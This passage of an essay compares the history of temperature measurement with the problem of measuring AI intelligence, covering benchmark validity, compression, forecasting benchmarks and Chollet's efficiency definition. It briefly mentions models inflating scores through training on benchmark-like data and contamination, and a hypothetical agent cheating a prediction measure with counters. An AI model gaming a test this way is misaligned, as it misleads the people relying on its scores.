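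Scientists made the boiling point reliable by specifying how to boil the water. They fixed the pressure, used ordinary water in ordinary, slightly dirty vessels, and held the thermometer in the steam. They were also lucky that air nearly always contains dust and that nobody had thought to filter it, because John Aitken found in the 1880s that steam in dust-free air can cool well below its usual point without condensing. Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, quotes Chang's conclusion that if nature doesn't supply good fixed points, people have to manufacture them.

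AI testers have a similar problem with harnesses, which changed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score far more than using a glass or metal vessel changes the boiling point of water. They can solve it the same way, by writing down the conditions and keeping to them.

### Which thermometer is right?

Figures from Chang's book in NYU's slides show that thermometers filled with different liquids give different readings, even when each has the same two fixed points and the space between them is divided into 100 equal parts.

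| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 0 °C | 0 °C |
| 25 °C | 22 °C | 5 °C |
| 50 °C | 44 °C | 26 °C |
| 75 °C | 70 °C | 57 °C |
| 100 °C | 100 °C | 100 °C |

All three thermometers are right at both ends, but at most one can be right in the middle. To be right there, a thermometer needs a liquid that expands evenly with temperature. To find out which liquid does, someone has to compare each liquid's volume with the true temperature at many points, which requires a thermometer they already know is right.

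Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means to do with laws). To measure a quantity X that you can't observe, such as temperature, you observe another quantity Y, such as the height of the mercury in a thermometer, and work out X from a law, X = *f*(Y). Testing the law requires values of both X and Y, but you can only get values of X by assuming the law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the physicist Ernst Mach concluded that there was no fact about which liquid expands more evenly, and that scientists had to pick one.

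De Luc tried to test thermometers without already having a reliable one. He mixed water at known temperatures in different proportions and calculated what the temperature of each mixture should be. Equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should give 40 degrees on his scale, where water boils at 80. A mercury thermometer read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he declared that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. But his method assumes that it takes the same amount of heat to warm water by each degree. John Dalton thought this was false and that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc supposed, while René-Just Haüy thought they were cooler. Both were reasoning from the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric, so they had no way to settle the question without a better thermometer.

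In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault made progress by testing only whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with each other, not whether any of them was right. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 °C and one made of ordinary glass read 354 °C. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 °C of each other up to about 340 °C. The test assumes almost nothing about heat, only that a thing can't have two temperatures at once.

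This is a test of reliability, and it can't establish validity. Two kinds of thermometer might each have passed and still disagreed with each other, and the test would have given Regnault no way to choose between them. His own apparatus also used a mercury thermometer, which he had just discredited, to correct for the air in some narrow connecting tubes. The tubes held so little air that an error there barely changed the result.

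Chang calls this way of working epistemic iteration. Scientists use a standard they know is imperfect to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first. Chang compares this to wearing scratched glasses that are still good enough for the wearer to see the scratches. NYU's slides on a later chapter include this example and also compare iteration to Newton's method, which solves an equation by repeatedly improving a guess. If the first guess is bad enough, the later guesses never converge.

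### Kelvin's engine

Kelvin wanted a temperature scale that didn't depend on mercury, air or any other substance. Sadi Carnot had imagined a perfect heat engine that takes in heat from somewhere hot, does work, and gives out heat somewhere cold, and had shown that its efficiency depends only on the two temperatures. In 1848 Kelvin used this result to propose a scale on which a unit of heat that drops by one degree always does the same amount of work.

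Carnot had assumed that all the heat comes out at the bottom, as water does from a waterwheel. James Joule persuaded Kelvin that some of it turns into work, so Kelvin had to start again. His 1854 definition makes the ratio of two temperatures equal to the ratio of the heat taken in to the heat given out:

T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

If an ideal engine takes in 400 units of heat from its hot side and releases 300 to its cold side, the hot side's absolute temperature is four-thirds that of the cold side.

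Nobody can build a perfect engine, so this definition couldn't be applied to real thermometers until Joule and Kelvin connected the two. They pushed gases through a narrow opening and measured how much the gases cooled. An ideal gas wouldn't cool, and a thermometer filled with one would give the absolute temperature exactly, so the cooling showed how far off a real gas thermometer was. The error was small. At 300 °C the air thermometer read about 0.4 °C too low, according to a table in NYU's slides.

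They had used ordinary thermometers to calculate these corrections, which looks circular. Chang's defence draws on later work by Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier. You estimate the correction with the uncorrected thermometer, recalibrate the thermometer, and repeat both steps as long as the corrections keep shrinking; if they stop shrinking, something is wrong.

The definition of temperature came last, and earlier measurements helped to shape it. Kelvin noticed that a quantity in Carnot's theory was very nearly inversely proportional to the temperature on an air thermometer, counted from the point at which the air would have no pressure. He chose his 1854 definition to match, so he needed the theory as well as the measurements. The historian Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists usually accept a law long before they can measure well enough to test it. For example, Dalton's law that elements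 combine in whole-number proportions conflicted with some of the best measurements of the time, and chemists improved their methods by assuming that the law was right. History therefore gives some support to people who want a theory of intelligence before they trust any test of it, but the temperature case shows that measurement can begin without a finished definition.

### "Intelligence is what the tests test"

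Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, proposed a more drastic way out of the circle. He produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before. Every existing gauge broke down, so he had to keep inventing new ones and wondering what they measured. In 1927 he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". Length, for instance, is whatever you get by laying a ruler end to end. Psychologists took up this view, known as operationalism, much more eagerly than physicists did, according to *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*.

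The psychologist Edwin Boring had already applied an idea fairly close to Chang's to intelligence. In a 1923 article in *The New Republic*, he wrote that intelligence is what the tests test. He meant this as a narrow starting point that psychologists could widen as they learned more, though people often quote it as a joke at psychology's expense.

An operational definition fails as a permanent one. If the operation is the concept, every new operation creates a new concept, so length by ruler and length by radar are two different things. *Operationism again* traces this objection to L. J. Russell, who made it the year after Bridgman's book came out. Two IQ tests would measure two different intelligences, and a corrected edition of one of them would measure a third, so nobody could call the new edition an improvement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) adds that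 a test could never be invalid, because there would be nothing outside the test for it to measure incorrectly.

Bridgman later admitted that the sentence about operations went too far. His more modest rule was easier to defend. It allows two methods to share a name if their results agree wherever both apply. Under that rule, citing both GDPval and ARC-AGI-3 as evidence about AGI doesn't show that they measure the same thing, and researchers would have to check whether their results agree.

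Intelligence testing itself began with a practical problem. In 1904 the French government set up a commission on the schooling of children who couldn't keep up in ordinary classes. Alfred Binet, a member of the commission, and his colleague Théodore Simon complained that doctors were giving the same child different diagnoses. In 1905 Binet and Simon published a scale of 30 tasks in order of difficulty, from following a lit match with the eyes to explaining the difference between pairs of abstract words. A 1908 version grouped the tasks by the age at which most children could do them, so a tester could say that a ten-year-old was working at the level of a typical eight-year-old.

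Binet denied that his test measured intelligence the way a ruler measures length. It ranked children so that schools could find those who needed help. Like a thermoscope, which can show that one thing is hotter than another without a theory of heat, the test could do this without a theory of intelligence.

The psychologist Charles Spearman wanted a theory of intelligence. In 1904 he published correlations between boys' results at a small English school (a correlation of 1 means that two sets of results rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated). Every correlation was positive, from 0.83 between Classics and French down to 0.40 between music and the ability to tell musical pitches apart. Spearman proposed that one general ability, later called *g*, contributes to all the results. The pattern doesn't prove this, because another psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed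 in 1916 that many small abilities could produce the same pattern if each task drew on an overlapping set of them.

### What makes a test valid?

By the 1950s psychologists had plenty of tests but no agreed way to tell whether a test measured what it was supposed to. They had no better measure of intelligence to check an intelligence test against, as one can check a thermometer against a more accurate one.

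Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) that a construct, such as intelligence, gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. An intelligence test, for example, should give higher scores to older children, predict progress at school and agree with other intelligence tests, and it should not depend much on handwriting. Each prediction that comes true supports both the test and the theory. When one fails, either could be at fault. The construct can start out vague and become clearer as the network grows.

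Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden thought this was far too indirect. In *The Concept of Validity* (2004) they argued that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations aren't enough to show this. A vocabulary test, for example, might predict school results because both depend on how many books a child has at home.

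The history of heat gives their view some support. Caloric had an impressive network of laws around it, and in 1821 Pierre-Simon Laplace used it to argue that gas thermometers give true temperatures, a conclusion that is very nearly correct. But caloric does not exist, so no instrument ever measured it, however consistent the laws were.

The causal account brings back the problem of definition, because showing that reasoning ability causes the scores on a reasoning test requires saying what reasoning ability is and how it produces an answer. But a test can be valid before anyone can show that it is. Temperature existed in 1700 and made the liquid in thermometers rise, so by Borsboom's standard those thermometers were valid, if crude, even though the people using them had mostly wrong ideas about why it rose. Under the causal account, it is therefore much harder to prove that a system has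 general intelligence than to find out whether this year's systems are ahead of last year's.

AI researchers can experiment on the causes of a test score in a way that psychologists can't, since no one can raise the same child twice. They can train one copy of a model with material that resembles the test and another copy without it, then compare the scores to see how much that material contributed.

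### Where AI differs from hot water

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, cite Chang to support building scales for AI's abilities from familiar reference points. They say that nobody found the metre or the degree in nature, and that people could in principle agree on reference points for reasoning as they did for heat. This is a reasonable way to start. The ten-domain scores in *A Definition of AGI* may be no better than a thermoscope, but they rank GPT-5 above GPT-4, as nearly everyone who used both models would.

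The comparison with temperature has limits. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that AI has many overlapping, poorly defined attributes, whereas temperature is one quantity. But temperature was not recognized as a single quantity at first. People confused it with the amount of heat in an object until Joseph Black separated the two around 1760. A thermometer in melting ice gives a steady reading while the ice absorbs heat, so it can't be measuring the amount of heat. A rough instrument thus showed that one word covered two things, and the same could happen with "general intelligence". Sherry (2011) credits Black with making temperature a true quantity, and thinks its history is a better guide to measuring minds than formal theories of measurement are.

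Some concepts never turn into quantities. The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt give poverty as an example, because it has too many aspects to fit on one scale without losing much of its meaning, and because the best measure depends on its purpose. Joel Michell criticizes psychologists for mostly assuming, without checking, that mental attributes are quantities. If AGI is like poverty, better tests will produce more separate scores that can't be combined into a single number, though researchers could still use them to track progress. Researchers can test whether AI's abilities rise together closely enough to justify one number.

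A more serious difference is that AI companies train their systems to do well on the tests. Water's boiling point doesn't change when the Royal Society publishes a report about it. A thermometer works only if *f*, the law connecting its reading to the temperature, stays the same from one use to the next. When a company trains a model on thousands of puzzles like those in a benchmark, the score can rise a lot while the ability rises only a little, which means *f* has changed, and by a different amount for each company. Children can practise for IQ tests too, but not on that scale.

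Testers respond by writing new tests, which fixes that problem but makes it harder to improve tests iteratively, because iteration depends on comparing each test with its replacement. Regnault could compare an old thermometer with a new one by putting both in the same bath. An AI benchmark may be useless within a couple of years because every new model gets nearly everything right, which leaves only a short period for comparing it with its replacement.

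Finally, thermometry had independent instruments that agreed. When Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury, he used an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which works by electricity. All gave about −40 °C. None was trustworthy at that temperature, but they worked in such different ways that they were unlikely to share the same mistake. A similar comparison counted against the potter Josiah Wedgwood, who measured the heat of kilns by how much a piece of clay shrank. His critics used other methods that were just as poorly established, according to NYU's slides. The main evidence in the critics' favour was that their results agreed with each other and not with Wedgwood's.

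AI benchmarks often agree about which model is best, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Most benchmarks use written questions with known answers and test models trained on much of the same internet text, so the benchmarks could easily share an error. Tests of the same ability have also given conflicting results. Romero and colleagues describe early studies in which language models came close to people at working out what others believe, and later ones in which the same apparent ability was brittle. Those models are old now, but newer models don't resolve the disagreement because it was between tests.

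AI testing is therefore closer to Halley's workshops than to Regnault's laboratory. But anyone can apply Regnault's check to a benchmark without first defining AGI. Two teams could write separate versions of the benchmark from the same instructions and give both to the same models. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the benchmark fails the check, as mercury thermometers did.

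## What does a measure based on prediction capture?

A tester can score predictions without defining intelligence. The tester hides what comes next, the system assigns a probability to each possibility, and the tester then reveals the outcome. The score is in bits, which mean the same thing for a chatbot, a weather model and a person. Two teams testing the same system on the same data should also get the same score.

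### Log loss and compression

Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities a system assigned to the outcomes that occurred. It is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2, and lower is better.

| Probability given to what happened | Cost in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.014 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 |

Suppose 100 symbols arrive one at a time, each a 0 or a 1. A system that gives every symbol a probability of 1/2 has a log loss of 1 bit per symbol, or 100 bits in total. A system that always gives the correct symbol a probability of 0.9 has a total log loss of about 15 bits.

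That second system always favours the right symbol, which real systems rarely do. If it gave its top prediction a probability of 0.9 every time and was wrong ten times in 100, its total loss would be 47 bits. If it made the same ten errors with a probability of 0.99, its loss would be 68 bits. Log loss therefore penalises overconfidence, and a system minimises its expected loss by reporting the probability it actually holds.

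These totals are also the sizes of compressed files. A method called arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor, as long as the sender and the receiver run the same predictor. The sender cuts a line from 0 to 1 into two pieces, whose lengths are the predicted probabilities of the two symbols. The sender keeps the piece for the symbol that actually occurred, then cuts that piece in the same way for the next symbol, and so on. After 100 symbols, each predicted with probability 0.9, the remaining piece is 0.9¹⁰⁰ of the line, or about one part in 38,000, and specifying its position takes about 15 bits. The receiver makes the same cuts and uses those bits to recover the symbols.

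The receiver also needs a copy of the predictor, so strictly the predictor's size should count toward the compressed size. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes this but leaves it out, because with enough text it adds a negligible amount per character.

### The best possible predictor

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff worked out what an ideal predictor would do. It takes every program that could have produced the data so far, gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and combines their weighted predictions of what comes next. This is a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, but it gives 58 next. Solomonoff's predictor would give 10 a much higher probability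 than 58, because "add 2" makes a much shorter program.

The weights also limit how much worse the ideal predictor can do than a program that describes the true source of the data. If that program is 50 bits long, it starts with a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰, and the predictor's total log loss can never exceed the program's by more than 50 bits, however much data there is.

Nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No general method can compute this length, because some short programs run for an extremely long time and there is no sure way to tell whether they will ever stop and print the data.

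### From predicting to acting

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter extended this from predicting to acting. They defined intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then wrote that as a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), over all environments μ in E

- **π** is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, based on everything that has happened so far.
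- **μ** is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward in response.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.
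- **Υ(π)** is the agent's universal intelligence.

Deep Blue plays chess superbly but gets a very low score, because it can do nothing else and chess takes a fairly long program to describe. A crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores much higher. The top score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff's weights to choose the actions with the highest expected reward.

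Υ measures action because predicting well isn't enough to achieve goals. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent stands at the bottom of a playground slide. Resting earns a small reward on every turn. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down on the next turn earns sixteen times what resting on that turn would. An agent could predict these rewards correctly and still never climb. Legg and Hutter make the same point in criticizing another researcher's test, saying that success in the real world takes more than being an "insightful spectator".

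They also criticise the C-Test, which José Hernández-Orallo based on Solomonoff's ideas, because the test-taker only completes sequences and never acts on anything. In an easy item, the sequence a, d, g, j continues with m. In a harder one, a, a, z, c, y, e, x continues with g. The C-Test avoids uncomputable quantities by counting a program's running time as well as its length. People have taken it, with plausible results, but nobody can take the full test behind Υ because it has infinitely many environments and their weights are uncomputable.

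A tester could generate random programs to serve as environments and average an agent's results over them. Legg and Veness (2011) set out to build a practical test of this kind in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They believed that progress would be hard to measure reliably without a precise definition of intelligence. Υ is about as precise as a definition can be, but they still had to design a test. There was a similar gap between Kelvin's perfect engine and a real gas thermometer, though Joule and Kelvin could work out how far the thermometer differed from the ideal. It is much harder to work out how far an average over a few thousand sampled environments differs from an infinite sum.

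Υ also depends on the arbitrary choice of a programming language, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine, because a program's length varies with the language it is written in. Switching languages changes any K by no more than the length of a translation program, but even a 100-bit translator could change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. In a language with a one-symbol command for chess, chess would be among the simplest environments, and Deep Blue would be rated highly intelligent. *Universal Intelligence* recommends very simple reference machines and predicts that the choice will matter little for highly capable agents, but it concedes that nobody has found an elegant solution.

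*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects the weights because it doesn't accept Occam's razor as a reason to count simple environments more. This seems a fair criticism of Υ as a measure of AGI, because people care about how a system does in hospitals and offices, which are not simple environments in any description language.

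### Scoring prediction alone

In *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Gamez imagines two agents that both work out how to move a heavy rock 50 metres, but only one is strong enough to do it. A reward-based measure would give the stronger agent a higher intelligence score. To avoid this problem, Gamez proposes scoring only the agents' predictions.

In this scheme an agent predicts its own future inputs, so a robot with only distance sensors isn't penalized for failing to predict smells. The tester compares each prediction with the true probabilities, using a distance that runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. The score is the sum of 1 minus that distance over every situation the agent can tell apart. A weight reduces the credit for predictions that are easy to compress, so a dull environment counts for less, and another correction stops two nearly identical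 environments from counting twice. The total is the agent's "crystallized" predictive intelligence, and its rate of change is the agent's "fluid" predictive intelligence.

Gamez has tried this measure on a simple agent that explores mazes and predicts what its four sensors will show after each move. The trial shows that a computer can calculate the score as the agent learns, but not that the score measures intelligence, since the agent has no exam results or career to compare it with.

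Gamez also admits that an agent could cheat by filling its memory with counters that go up by one at every step and then predicting them. The formula also gives credit for guessing. A 50–50 guess about something certain scores 0.46 out of 1, though subtracting a random guesser's score would help.

*Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) surveys variations on an older idea from Bill Hibbard, in which predictors compete against opponents in a guessing game. A predictor scores higher if it defeats opponents whose running time grows faster. This is another way to measure intelligence by prediction without using external rewards.

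### Compressing text

Text compression is a more practical test. Matt Mahoney proposed it in 1999 as a replacement for Turing's game. When Legg and Hutter described the idea in 2007, the best programs needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people needed about 1. They also reported a good objection, that a young child knows a lot about dealing with the world but would be hopeless at compressing an encyclopedia.

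Huang and colleagues tested whether language models that compress text better also do better on benchmarks. They used 31 models and 12 benchmarks in three areas: knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. For each area, they collected around 100 million characters of recent text that the models were unlikely to have seen, such as new code from GitHub, and measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress it. The correlation between bits per character and average benchmark score was about −0.95 in each area and −0.93 overall. A straight line predicted the overall scores to within about three percentage points.

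The test also helped to expose contamination. Three Qwen models scored higher in mathematics than their compression predicted, and a separate check suggested that they had seen benchmark questions during training. Huang and colleagues left them out of the mathematics correlation. Testers can replace the text every month, so this test would be harder for a company to prepare for than a fixed list of questions.

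The correlation was much weaker when the text didn't match the benchmark, for example between compression of code and scores on common-sense questions. So by choosing the text, a tester also chooses which abilities to measure. The method also works only on base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants. Most people use models that have had this further training, which changes a model's probabilities so that it no longer predicts ordinary text in the same way.

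*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) followed up on the code results and found that the relationship between compression and coding ability isn't linear. It tested newer models on several programming languages and on tasks such as explaining and repairing code. On the earlier study's three coding benchmarks, it found no clear correlation for these models, partly because of formatting problems. One small model gave 136 empty answers on a single benchmark, and a little extra training on how to lay out an answer cut that to one.

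With that fixed and a broader set of tasks, bits per character had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the benchmark score. Each equal reduction in bits per character multiplies the score by roughly the same factor, instead of adding the same number of points. They think the earlier straight line was one end of this curve. The two measures mostly rank models in the same order but give different gaps between them, as mercury and alcohol thermometers do with temperatures.

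### Forecasting real events

Questions about the future prevent contamination because their answers can't be in the training data yet. In ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, AI systems estimate the probabilities of future events. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and others come from databases of things like share prices and armed conflicts.

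ForecastBench uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A forecast of 0.8 for an event that happens gets a penalty of 0.04, and a forecast of 0.5 always gets 0.25. Unlike log loss, the Brier score has a maximum penalty, so one very bad forecast has a limited effect on the average. Since March 2026 the institute has mainly reported the same results on a scale from 0 to 100%, on which always guessing 0.5 scores 50%, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*.

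The human comparison is with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. In October 2025 the best model tested, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, worse than the superforecasters' 0.081, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that it probably had. The evidence fits a tie better than an AI lead. If Cassi AI's entry were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance 41% of the time.

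Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disagreed in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the human results come from a single round in 2024, so improving AI systems are still being compared with human forecasts made two years ago. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but its objection is sound. The two groups answered different questions, so comparing them requires a statistical adjustment, which becomes less reliable as the time between their forecasts grows. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

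A bigger problem with the market questions is that forecasters see the market's own price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared each forecaster's score with the score they would have got by copying that price. Of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by 11 August, 442 had done worse than the price, and none had clearly beaten it after a correction for the number of comparisons. Cassi AI's entry and the superforecasters came closest. A high score on these questions may therefore show good judgement about when to trust other people's predictions, which is useful but isn't the same as working out what will happen.

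Other comparisons are less favourable to AI. *AI forecasting in 2026*, an overview of 11 analyses, reports that professional forecasters still led individual bots on another leaderboard, FutureEval. It also casts doubt on papers that claim parity based on questions about past events, because information about the outcome can leak into what the system reads.

### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses and could predict their positions, but he didn't know why they moved that way. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explained the ellipses and also applied to many other things. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an AI that learns to predict orbits also learns the law that explains them.

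They trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect). Then they trained it a little further on a new task, predicting the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

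The model's force predictions were poor. When the researchers used software to find a formula that fit the predictions, it produced a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law all five times, so the task was possible.

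A light planet and a heavy one follow nearly the same path around a star, so orbits reveal little about a planet's mass, and a model can predict them without working it out. This is a possible objection to the test by Vafa and colleagues, who partly addressed it by supplying two force values from each solar system in the test. They also trained a second model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and its formula was wrong too.

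The results were similar for the board game Othello. Several kinds of model learned to name legal moves more than 99% of the time. When one of them had to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged, so it had learned only as much about the board as its training required.

In an extra test on five solar systems, the researchers gave o3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet and a few of the forces, without saying that these were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The test was small and those models are now well over a year old, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

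*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the orbit model's failure to the way it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours. It never learned this properly, and without accurate positions it couldn't work out distances.

Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead and added some noise during training. They then varied how many past positions the model was given. A model given 100 positions internally represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, and the force less well. A model given only two represented the force almost perfectly. Two positions are enough to work out where a planet is and how fast it is moving, which is all you need to apply Newton's law.

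This shows the failure wasn't inevitable, but it is weaker evidence of understanding than it sounds. Liu and colleagues looked for the force inside the model, but a model can contain a quantity without using it for anything new. Their simulations also kept the strength of the star's gravity fixed, so the model had less to discover.

The model with the longer memory, which fitted ellipses, predicted better and coped better with noise. This is a problem for measures of prediction, because anyone choosing between the two models by their scores would have picked the Keplerian one over the Newtonian one. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) found that video models trained only to predict pixels learned physical laws to varying degrees. Good prediction and a grasp of the underlying law sometimes go together, but a prediction score doesn't show when they do.

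### Scoring a system while it learns

Most of these tests score a system after it has finished learning. Cumulative log loss, which statisticians also call prequential (from "predictive" and "sequential"), starts counting at the beginning. The system predicts the first item, pays for its prediction, sees the answer, learns from it, and goes on to the second:

L = −log₂ p(x₁) − log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log₂ p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

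Here p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability the system gives to the second item given the first. Suppose a system starts with no information about a source that produces only 1s. It gives the first 1 a probability of 1/2 and, after k of them, gives the next one a probability of (k + 1)/(k + 2). Its log loss is one bit on the first 1 and about 0.014 bits on the hundredth. The total for all 100 is 6.7 bits, half of it from the first nine. A test that began after the hundredth symbol would record almost perfect prediction and none of the learning that produced it.

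Two systems that end up predicting equally well can therefore have very different totals, and the faster learner has the lower one. The total is also the full size of the compressed file. No trained model has to be sent with it, because the receiver can start with the same untrained system and learn alongside the sender. Solomonoff's predictor has a guarantee that limits this total. In the earlier example, learning can add at most 50 bits.

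A model can still get a low total because of what it already knows. One that has read thousands of physics textbooks will have a low total on a sequence of planetary positions, even if it learns slowly. Testers would need unfamiliar data to separate learning from prior knowledge, and how to measure the speed of learning a new skill is a large question in itself. Gamez's measure of fluid intelligence has the opposite fault, because a system that already predicts everything cannot improve and so scores zero.

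Even a perfectly fair version scores a system only on data that someone else chose. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an object that moves in a circle around a fixed centre. The pull towards the centre could weaken with the square of the distance, as gravity does, or grow in proportion to the distance, as a spring's does. With the right starting speed, both laws produce the same circle at the same pace.

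A system that assumed gravity and one that assumed a spring would get the same cumulative score on a recording of that circle, even if the recording were perfect and lasted forever. To find out which is right, someone has to move the object to twice the distance and let go. A spring would then pull it inward eight times as hard as gravity would. Being able to request that experiment would not raise a system's score on a prediction test, because the tester has already chosen the data.

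## How can the speed of learning something new be measured?

Like cumulative log loss, a school exam can't separate fast learning from prior knowledge. Two people might get the same mark in Spanish even though one has lived in Madrid for ten years and the other started learning a month ago. The mark shows only that they know about the same amount of Spanish. To find out who is better at learning languages, you'd have to ask how much each has studied and what they knew when they began.

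François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, based a definition of intelligence on this point in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet argues that skill at a task is a poor guide to intelligence because developers can produce it by building their own knowledge of the task into the system or by training the system on unlimited data. One of his examples is OpenAI's system for playing the video game *Dota 2*, which beat the world champions after practising for the equivalent of 45,000 years. But it could play with only a small share of the game's characters, and ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days of getting access.

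### Skill per unit of experience

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. Slightly simplified, the formula is:

I = average over tasks T of [ w × θ × Σ p × GD / (P + E) ]

The sum runs over curricula, each a course of experience that brings the system to the required skill at the task.

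- **w** is how much the tester values the task.
- **θ** is the level of skill that counts as having learned it.
- **p** is the probability of the curriculum.
- **GD** is generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1. It is the share of the solution that a learner would still have to work out after finding the best solution to the training examples.
- **P** is priors, the share of the solution that the system had at the start.
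- **E** is experience, the relevant information that the system meets and has not yet absorbed. A slow learner therefore pays for the same lesson more than once.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalization difficulty (GD) of 0.5, and both start with a tenth of the solution. The first needs an experience (E) of 0.4, so its efficiency is 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The second needs five times as much experience, so its E is 2 and its efficiency is 0.5 / 2.1, or about 0.24. An ordinary test at the end would give them the same score.

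Nobody can measure GD, P or E, because Chollet defines all three through the length of the shortest program that solves the task, and no general method can compute that length. Even with a good estimate of it, finding P would require working out how much of the solution is already inside a network with billions of parameters, or inside a person after millions of years of evolution and a childhood. Nobody knows p either, because nobody can list every possible curriculum. Testers choose the remaining two terms, w and θ.

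The formula is about as far from a usable test as Legg and Hutter's was, but test designers can still draw some practical advice from it. They should pick tasks on which all test-takers start with roughly the same knowledge, make the test unlike the training, and measure how much experience each test-taker needs.

### An adaptive test and an artificial scientist

Hernández-Orallo, who devised the C-Test, and David Dowe had already tried to measure learning in *Measuring Universal Intelligence* (2010), which proposed an "anytime" test that the tester can stop at any moment and still get a score. The test-taker explores small worlds where some actions bring rewards and others penalties. The test begins with very simple worlds and very little time in each. The worlds get more complex as the test-taker does well and simpler as it does badly, so a tester could in principle give the same test to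 a chimpanzee, a person or a program without knowing in advance which is cleverer. Random behaviour earns zero on average, and a longer test gives a more accurate score.

In 2011, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave people a simplified version of the test, and a basic learning algorithm did about as well as the people. Almost nobody would accept that the two were equally intelligent, so this version was probably missing most of what people are good at.

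Michael Timothy Bennett set a more ambitious target in a 2025 overview of AGI research. Bennett treats intelligence as the ability to adapt with limited resources, and AGI as an "artificial scientist". A scientist has to decide what to investigate, form hypotheses, and test them without wasting data or energy. This is a sensible standard for learning, because developers can't train a system on the answers to a question that nobody has answered. It also accounts for energy use, which Chollet's formula doesn't. But Bennett's proposal doesn't include a test for scoring a system, and discoveries are too rare and too different from one another to serve as a convenient test.

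### From puzzles to games

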